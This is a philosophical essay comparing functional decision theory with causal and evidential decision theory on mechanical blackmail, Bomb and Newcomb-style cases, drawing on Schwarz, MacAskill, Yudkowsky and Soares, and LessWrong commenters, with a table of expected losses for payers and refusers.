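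In omnizoid's case, a fallible blackmailer demands $1 and has a one in a googol (10^100) chance of threatening someone who would refuse. Heighn values the damage at $1,000,000 and still defends refusing, but says FDT would pay if the blackmailer threatened everybody and one victim in a googol refused. To the objection that the threat has already come, Heighn replies that the agent makes her decision twice, first in the blackmailer's head and then in her own. If she decides in the blackmailer's head not to pay, she almost certainly gets no threat.

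This explains why refusing is a good policy, but it doesn't fit the person who refuses after the letter has arrived. The blackmailer predicted that she would decide to pay, but she decided to refuse, and her refusal has not prevented anything.

### Whether she might be the predicted version

Another way to defend refusal is to deny that the person reading the letter must be the real victim. In 2020 a reader told Schwarz about an argument by dxu, a LessWrong user. According to dxu, the "you" facing blackmail in the story could be the version of you in the blackmailer's prediction, and your decision determines which of the two you are. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, but if you refuse, you are very likely a hypothetical person whose refusal keeps the real one safe.

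Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. He seems right if the blackmailer works from notes or reads her victim's face, because then there is no second person who could be wondering about a letter.

The argument is stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation. Something with Fiona's thoughts then reads a letter before the program starts, so anyone holding a letter may be unsure whether she is real or simulated. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, whereas he knows that he is. This helps less than it seems to, because an accurate simulation would also output "I am conscious, so I must be real" and then pay, and the blackmailer would start the program.

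He also says that decision theory generally assumes self-interest, so if he were the simulation, he would have no reason to care about the man outside. A commenter under MacAskill's post applies this to Bomb. A selfish agent reasons that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She therefore takes Right. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this selfishness, because its agents value whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Someone replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but noted that the agent had not done so, and did not know how to show that she was wrong to take Right.

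Caring about the real victim is not enough to make a CDT agent refuse either. Suppose the simulation is perfect and Carl wants to save the real Carl money, whichever one he is. If he expects both versions to pay, he thinks there is an even chance that he is the simulation. Paying costs the real Carl $1,000 either way. Refusing costs the real Carl nothing if he is the simulation and $1,000,000 if he is real. That averages $500,000, so he pays.

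If Carl instead expects both versions to refuse, he concludes that he is the simulation, because the real Carl would never get a letter. He refuses, because if he paid, the blackmailer would send a letter to the real Carl, who would refuse and lose $1,000,000. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and a small error rate changes neither result. The possibility of being simulated can therefore give Carl a reason to refuse only if he already expects to refuse.

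### Judging by the odds that put her there

In his comments on MacAskill's post, Demski defends FDT without asking the agent to doubt that she is real or that the letter has come. He says that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with that construction. Bomb includes a failure rate for the predictor, which makes the odds a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. To Demski, objecting that the agent who takes Left burns in the one remaining case is like objecting to an excellent bet because it happened to lose. If MacAskill had stated only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, the problem would be radically different under FDT but unchanged under CDT and EDT.

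MacAskill's sandwich example doesn't count against this standard. As Demski answered, the best policy under the agent's original probabilities is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. But that answer doesn't show why she should use those probabilities when updating on what she has learned would lead to a different choice.

Vaniver, another commenter from MIRI, explains why with a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor stakes $2 against the agent's $1, but he pays only if he predicts that she would pay if she lost. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. Once she has lost, however, she is certain that paying will cost her $1 and bring her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the dollar. Anyone who predictably follows the principle therefore can't collect when she wins. Other commenters note that the principle also requires Parfit's hitchhiker not to pay his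 driver once he is safely in town.

Vaniver compares MacAskill's criticism to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. The comparison favours FDT unfairly, because the passengers can't get off the plane but the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a driver who accepts a small risk of a crash, sees a lorry coming and can still swerve. Nobody would tell the driver to carry on because the trip was a good bet when she set out. Demski could reply that the agent's readiness to take Right makes the predictor more likely to leave a bomb, while the driver's readiness to swerve has no effect on whether a lorry appears. MacAskill and Schwarz can accept this and still ask why it should matter to someone who is already looking at the bomb.

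Demski's reply works as well for a fallible predictor as for a perfect one, since the errors are part of the construction. But the agent has to know that construction. The letter in Schwarz's story could come from a blackmailer who misjudges one refuser in ten million or from one who writes to everybody, and FDT recommends opposite actions in the two cases.

One commenter thinks the agent in Bomb is more likely to have false information about the predictor than to be facing a real prediction error, and so should take Right. Even a small doubt can justify this choice because the loss is so large. If she values her life at $10 million and began with more than a 1 in 100,000 suspicion that the predictor plants bombs regardless of what people would choose, then taking Right is the better policy by FDT's own standard. The failure rate of one in a trillion trillion favors Left only if she trusts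 it almost completely.

### When refusal is fatal

A LessWrong post on quantum suicide and decision theory changes the threat in Mechanical Blackmail so that the program casts a magical curse that kills both the blackmailer and the agent unless the agent wires $1,000. The post argues that an FDT agent who refuses dies to make a statement from which she will never benefit, because the letter has come and the worlds in which it did not come aren't real. On this view, refusing makes sense only if she thinks of herself as spread across a real multiverse.

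One commenter answers that FDT needs no multiverse, because talk of other worlds is only shorthand for conditional probabilities. That seems correct, since Fiona can use an error rate of 0.09% while believing in a single world. The objection that the letter has already arrived is the same one Schwarz makes, and it is no stronger when the refuser dies, because a refuser who loses $1,000,000 and never meets another blackmailer also gets nothing back from her policy.

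Death does make the damage larger, so an agent following FDT pays at lower error rates. If she values her life at $10 million, she should refuse to pay $1,000 only if the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. At an error rate of 0.09%, Fiona refuses in the original case but pays in this one. If no amount of money could make up for dying, she pays at any error rate above zero. No real blackmailer is known to predict strangers nearly this well, so under FDT an actual person who faced such a demand should pay.

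Some commenters give reasons for refusing that don't rely on FDT. One says a blackmailer who has collected once will keep raising the price until the victim has nothing left. Another points out that a curse that works only once would remove this reason, much as Schwarz's assumptions do. A third says the refuser has no real choice left, because she gave up the option of paying when she became someone who would refuse. On this view, refusing now can be a bad idea even if the commitment was worth making. Fiona would not describe herself this way, since she thinks she is free to pay and that refusing is right.

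The post's author offers a harder case in the comments. An emperor likes to watch his bear chase prisoners, but he frees any prisoner he predicts would stand still, and his predictions are 99% accurate. A prisoner declares that he will stand still, but the emperor doesn't believe him and releases the bear. The prisoner now has a 25% chance of escaping if he runs and will die if he stands still. Before the emperor predicts, however, a policy of standing still gives the prisoner a 99% chance of survival, and a policy of running gives him about 26%. FDT therefore tells him to stand still even after the emperor releases the bear.

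One commenter agrees with FDT but finds the prisoner's state of mind odd, because the prisoner has to believe that the emperor is 99% accurate even about people who feel as sure as he does that they would stand still. This doubt helps FDT only if the emperor misjudges more than about 43% of such people, which is little better than chance, because only then is running the better policy. FDT recommends certain death here even when the predictor is not nearly infallible, so the case is a more serious problem for it than Bomb.

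## Whether refusers do better, and other ways to become one

Prisoners who would stand still in front of the emperor's bear survive far more often than prisoners who would run, although those who do meet the bear and stand still die. Defenders of FDT compare outcomes across all prisoners, while its critics compare outcomes only among those who meet the bear. They disagree about blackmail in the same way, and both comparisons for that case fit easily in one table.

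Suppose that 10,000 people would pay the blackmailer and 10,000 would refuse. She writes to every payer and, because her error rate is 0.09%, to nine refusers on average.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who get a letter | 10,000 | about 9 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | about $9,000,000 |
| Average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |
| Loss per person who gets a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

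Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the average loss per person, which is lower for refusers, while Schwarz relies on the average loss among people who get a letter, which is lower for payers. Both figures are correct. A more accurate blackmailer would lower refusers' average loss, but a refuser who got a letter would still lose $1,000,000.

At an error rate of 0.09%, the refusers' advantage is small enough for luck to reverse it. If the blackmailer misjudges eleven refusers instead of the expected nine, the refusers lose more in total than the payers do, although nearly every refuser still loses nothing. In groups of this size, she misjudges eleven or more about 29% of the time.

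### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should choose between theories of rational choice by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. They argue that everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if the correct theory were some other one that loving parents would have to hide from her.

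Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave as though one had. They add that a rational agent should never expect new information to harm her, whereas Eve would pay for a blindfold before she saw the transparent boxes. (She would also do well in Mechanical Blackmail if she had a firm habit of throwing letters away unopened.) But they think both arguments rest on the argument from utility, and they would recommend binding or blindfolding oneself if that were the way to get more utility.

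FDT's proponents don't claim that it does best in every problem. If a mind reader gave $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, for example, followers of other theories would do worse. Their claim covers only *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Mechanical Blackmail is fair by this standard, because the blackmailer targets people who would pay, whatever their reasons.

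Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have not formalised this notion of fairness. In their example of the difficulty, someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. The rule refers only to acts, so it sounds fair, but Fiona always loses and Carl may win. They think Fiona should be compared with Carl in a version of the game where the copy is of Carl, but they don't know how to convert such problems in general. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses, but it is hard to know how much that proves without a definition of fairness.

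Schwarz doubts that anyone could define fairness without favouring one decision theory. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist can say that the outcome of blackmail depends on whether the program is running, which the victim can't control, so the problem isn't fair. Most refusers also do well because of how they *would* respond to a letter that never comes, so the definition of fairness has to let counterfactual behaviour count too. Someone who already accepts FDT will find that natural, but a critic has no reason to.

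Schwarz would instead compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. In one such problem the agent already holds the letter, and a CDT agent ends up $999,000 better off than an FDT agent. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks that average bears on which rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. Even the engineer should avoid FDT in a world where someone punishes agents for using it. Bentham's Bulldog gives the actual world as an example, because academic philosophers will think you silly for adopting FDT and this will make you sad. A reader replies that for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its adoption.

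MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of confusing a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, with a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill reads them as mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life. CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, so on this reading they are not FDT's rivals. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything else. In practice he would choose quick heuristics, because no brain could calculate expected utilities at every moment.

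His distinction fits the table well, since the average loss is a way to rank kinds of people and the loss after the letter arrives is a way to rank acts. It means that the average alone can't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the right act is whichever one the best procedure would produce, though it doesn't refute that view.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge in which FDT agents do worse even on average. It is based on the original Newcomb's problem, which is like the transparent version except that the agent can't see into box B. In Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the original problem and puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she would have taken both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in this case, including FDT agents, but FDT agents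 get $1,000 and CDT agents get $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded this kind of case because the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour in a different dilemma. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than Newcomb's problem. In both, a demon favours people with a certain disposition, and nobody knows which demon they are more likely to meet. A reader of his blog objected that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, but vengeful demons are rare.

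It is less obvious that the world favours people who refuse blackmail. A firm might prefer employees who would quietly pay $1,000 over employees who would let a ruinous secret come out. This would be an ordinary firm, not a demon, rewarding payers for how they would act in another dilemma.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that Newcomb's Revenge depends on deception. To find out what an FDT agent would do in Newcomb's problem, the demon has to simulate her and let the simulated agent believe that she is really facing that problem. If the simulated agent knew that her choice might determine her winnings in Newcomb's Revenge, she would take both boxes, and the real agent would get $1,001,000.

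The post argues that anyone who allows such deception must also allow its mirror image, which it calls "Newcomb's Apology". In this case, the demon fills the opaque box for agents who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem, so the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. If the two cases are equally likely, they cancel out, leaving the problems without deception, where FDT wins or ties.

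This conclusion depends on which cases one cancels against each other. The post cancels Revenge against Apology, which leaves Newcomb's problem, where FDT does better. Schwarz cancels Revenge against Newcomb's problem. An agent who faces each of these two problems once, with perfect predictors, gets $1,001,000 in total if she follows FDT and $1,002,000 if she follows CDT. Which pairing is right depends on how often people meet each kind of predictor, and one can't infer that from symmetry.

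One commenter objected that a simulated agent who knew so much could tell she was in a simulation, which would make her useless for predicting the real agent. The response was that she knows only that she might be simulated. But then FDT's choice in Newcomb's problem is no longer fixed. If $1,000 is at stake in Newcomb's problem and $1 billion in the Revenge version, an FDT agent who could be in either takes both boxes. Another commenter proposed a definition of fairness that excludes Newcomb's problem, because its predictor punishes people for picking the act with the best causal effects.

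### Refusing without FDT

Someone who wants the refusers' lower average loss can become a refuser without accepting FDT. The other ways to become one involve different accounts of what she is doing if she gets a letter anyway.

Carl can buy a binding precommitment before the blackmailer makes her prediction, for instance by giving his money to a trustee who must not wire it to anyone. The precommitment is worth up to $1,000 to him against a perfect blackmailer and up to $100 at an error rate of 0.09%. It deters her as effectively as Fiona's policy does. If she writes to him by mistake, he will wish he could pay, but he can no longer choose to. Schwarz describes a bound agent as an automaton carrying out an earlier plan. He thinks a rational agent could end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem this way, though the agent could never rationally decide to take one box.

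The drawback is that Carl needs both a warning and a trustee. A resolution alone isn't enough because, as a commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out, someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. The blackmailer would foresee that Carl will break his resolution and would write to him anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares call reliance on such precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical" and recommend FDT as a way to do without them. But a reader of Bentham's Bulldog asks why, if Carl can make himself a follower of FDT, he couldn't also bind himself in other ways.

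Schwarz would rather change the agent's preferences than its decision theory. He imagines a victim so proud that he would sooner ruin himself along with the blackmailer than submit. Schwarz says that CDT agents with a "vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail, and when they do, they refuse because that is what they most want to do. A vengeful agent still prefers to follow his policy of refusing after the letter arrives, so the objection that it has already arrived doesn't apply to him. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured preferences like these instead of FDT.

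In Mechanical Blackmail, Carl's vengeful streak would have to be very strong. Publication costs him and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each, so he refuses only if hurting her by a dollar is worth more than 99.8 cents to him (assuming he minds her gains as much as he enjoys her losses). He would then also refuse a blackmailer who writes to everybody, and lose $1,000,000 where Fiona would lose $1,000. The dollar figures already include hurt pride, so a vengeful Carl faces a different problem. A commenter told Schwarz in 2022 that putting strategies into an agent's preferences leaves no standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz answered that someone has to decide what counts as success anyway.

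MacAskill's *global* causal decision theory leaves Carl's preferences alone. Under this theory, one evaluates acts, characters, rules and everything else by their effects. Paying is the right act, but a refuser may be the right sort of person to be if blackmailers can recognise refusers or if Carl will meet more blackmailers. He deters the blackmailer only if he actually becomes a refuser in time. If a letter then comes by mistake, he refuses, and MacAskill would call this an irrational act resulting from a rational disposition. These judgements are consistent because one is about the act and the other about the disposition. Someone holding the letter who wants to know what to do is asking about the act, so under this theory she should pay.

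Other philosophers had already proposed theories without this gap between act and disposition. Schwarz groups FDT with Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and Christopher Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory", and also sees a close resemblance to David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. On these theories, an agent chooses an act because agents who do well are disposed to choose it. She deters the blackmailer just as Fiona does and thinks it rational to refuse after the letter arrives, so she faces the same objection.

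Schwarz thinks FDT has an extra problem, because its followers consider more than their own dispositions. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having them. One commenter objected that the comparison with CDT is unfair, since a CDT agent's existence would not be at stake. Another said the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it. Schwarz replied that the man needs only a reason to believe that it was. The issue doesn't arise in Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer predicts the agent's own response.

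A proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's recommendations but doesn't present them as decision theory. Under "commitment theory", a person makes one "great commitment" in advance to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to, so she doesn't have to foresee blackmail. If a letter comes, she refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self, and she can agree with Schwarz that refusing is an irrational way to pursue what she wants now.

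Even if the great commitment is good by definition, as the proposal assumes, whether it includes refusing blackmail depends on the predictors the agent is likely to meet. Schwarz devised Newcomb's Revenge as an argument against this sort of general commitment made in advance. The commitment also has to be made in time. Someone who first hears of commitment theory with the letter in her hand has no promise to keep and can pay, whereas FDT would require her to refuse.

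### A blackmailer who ignores predictions

Refusers deter only a blackmailer who acts on her predictions, so we also need to consider how she decides. Suppose first that she can't predict anything. She decides whether to start the program, and then Carl decides whether to pay. Carl will pay once the program is running, so she starts it.

In another equilibrium of this game, Carl's strategy is to refuse and the blackmailer does not start the program. It is an equilibrium because neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually dismiss equilibria like this one because Carl would not want to refuse if the program did start. Accurate prediction makes it credible, since the blackmailer responds to Carl's policy as though Carl had committed to it first.

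A blackmailer gets the advantage if she can commit first to blackmailing everyone, whatever she predicts, and her victims know it. FDT agents pay such a blackmailer, so if all 20,000 people in the table followed FDT, she would collect $20 million. A blackmailer who acted on perfect predictions would collect nothing from them.

She can make FDT agents pay without ignoring her predictions entirely, because any error rate above the break-even point of 0.1% is enough. If everyone she meets follows FDT, they all pay, so she never misjudges a refuser and her inaccuracy does her no harm. She couldn't exploit a sufficiently vengeful Carl this way, because he refuses at any error rate.

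If the blackmailer committed herself because she foresaw that FDT agents would then pay, her commitment depends on their policy towards committed blackmailers. Had she foreseen that they would refuse, she would not have taken up blackmail, since blackmailing 20,000 refusers would cost her $20 billion. Fiona should therefore refuse her too, provided that the blackmailer predicts well enough when deciding whether to commit. But if a blackmailer committed herself without thinking about her victims' response, her commitment doesn't depend on their policy, so Fiona pays her.

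Fiona may not be able to tell from the letter which sort of blackmailer she faces. Pragmatic FDT, also from July 2026, includes a rule for this kind of doubt. An agent starts with the act that CDT recommends, then looks for something that matches her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or checking a predictor's record. If she finds a match, she works out which output would be best if it is real, allows for the chance that it isn't, and departs from CDT only if she expects to gain. Under this procedure, Fiona would refuse in Mechanical Blackmail only if she were more than 99.9% sure of the match. However, under the same proposal she falls back on CDT when others try to extort her through their predictions. Taken literally, that would mean paying once the letter has come.

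Its proposer treats any predictor who asks what an agent *would* do as another player in a game, and compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data, but a failed attack wastes his work and brings bad publicity and trouble with the police, so he first predicts whether the company would pay. If the company's policy is to refuse, he usually leaves it alone. Occasionally he wrongly predicts that it will pay, and it loses its data, a loss the proposer accepts as part of having a good policy. Responders in the ultimatum game accept a similar loss when they turn down an unfair split of some money and get nothing, and the players making the offers learn to offer them more. On this view, the dispute over FDT is an old one about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial, and appealing to the word "rational" doesn't settle it.

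The comparison with the ultimatum game gives FDT only limited support, though it makes refusal look more familiar. People who turn down an unfair split often resent it or expect to play again, and a CDT agent with the same feelings or expectations could turn it down too. But Schwarz's victim has no wish for revenge and will never face blackmail again.
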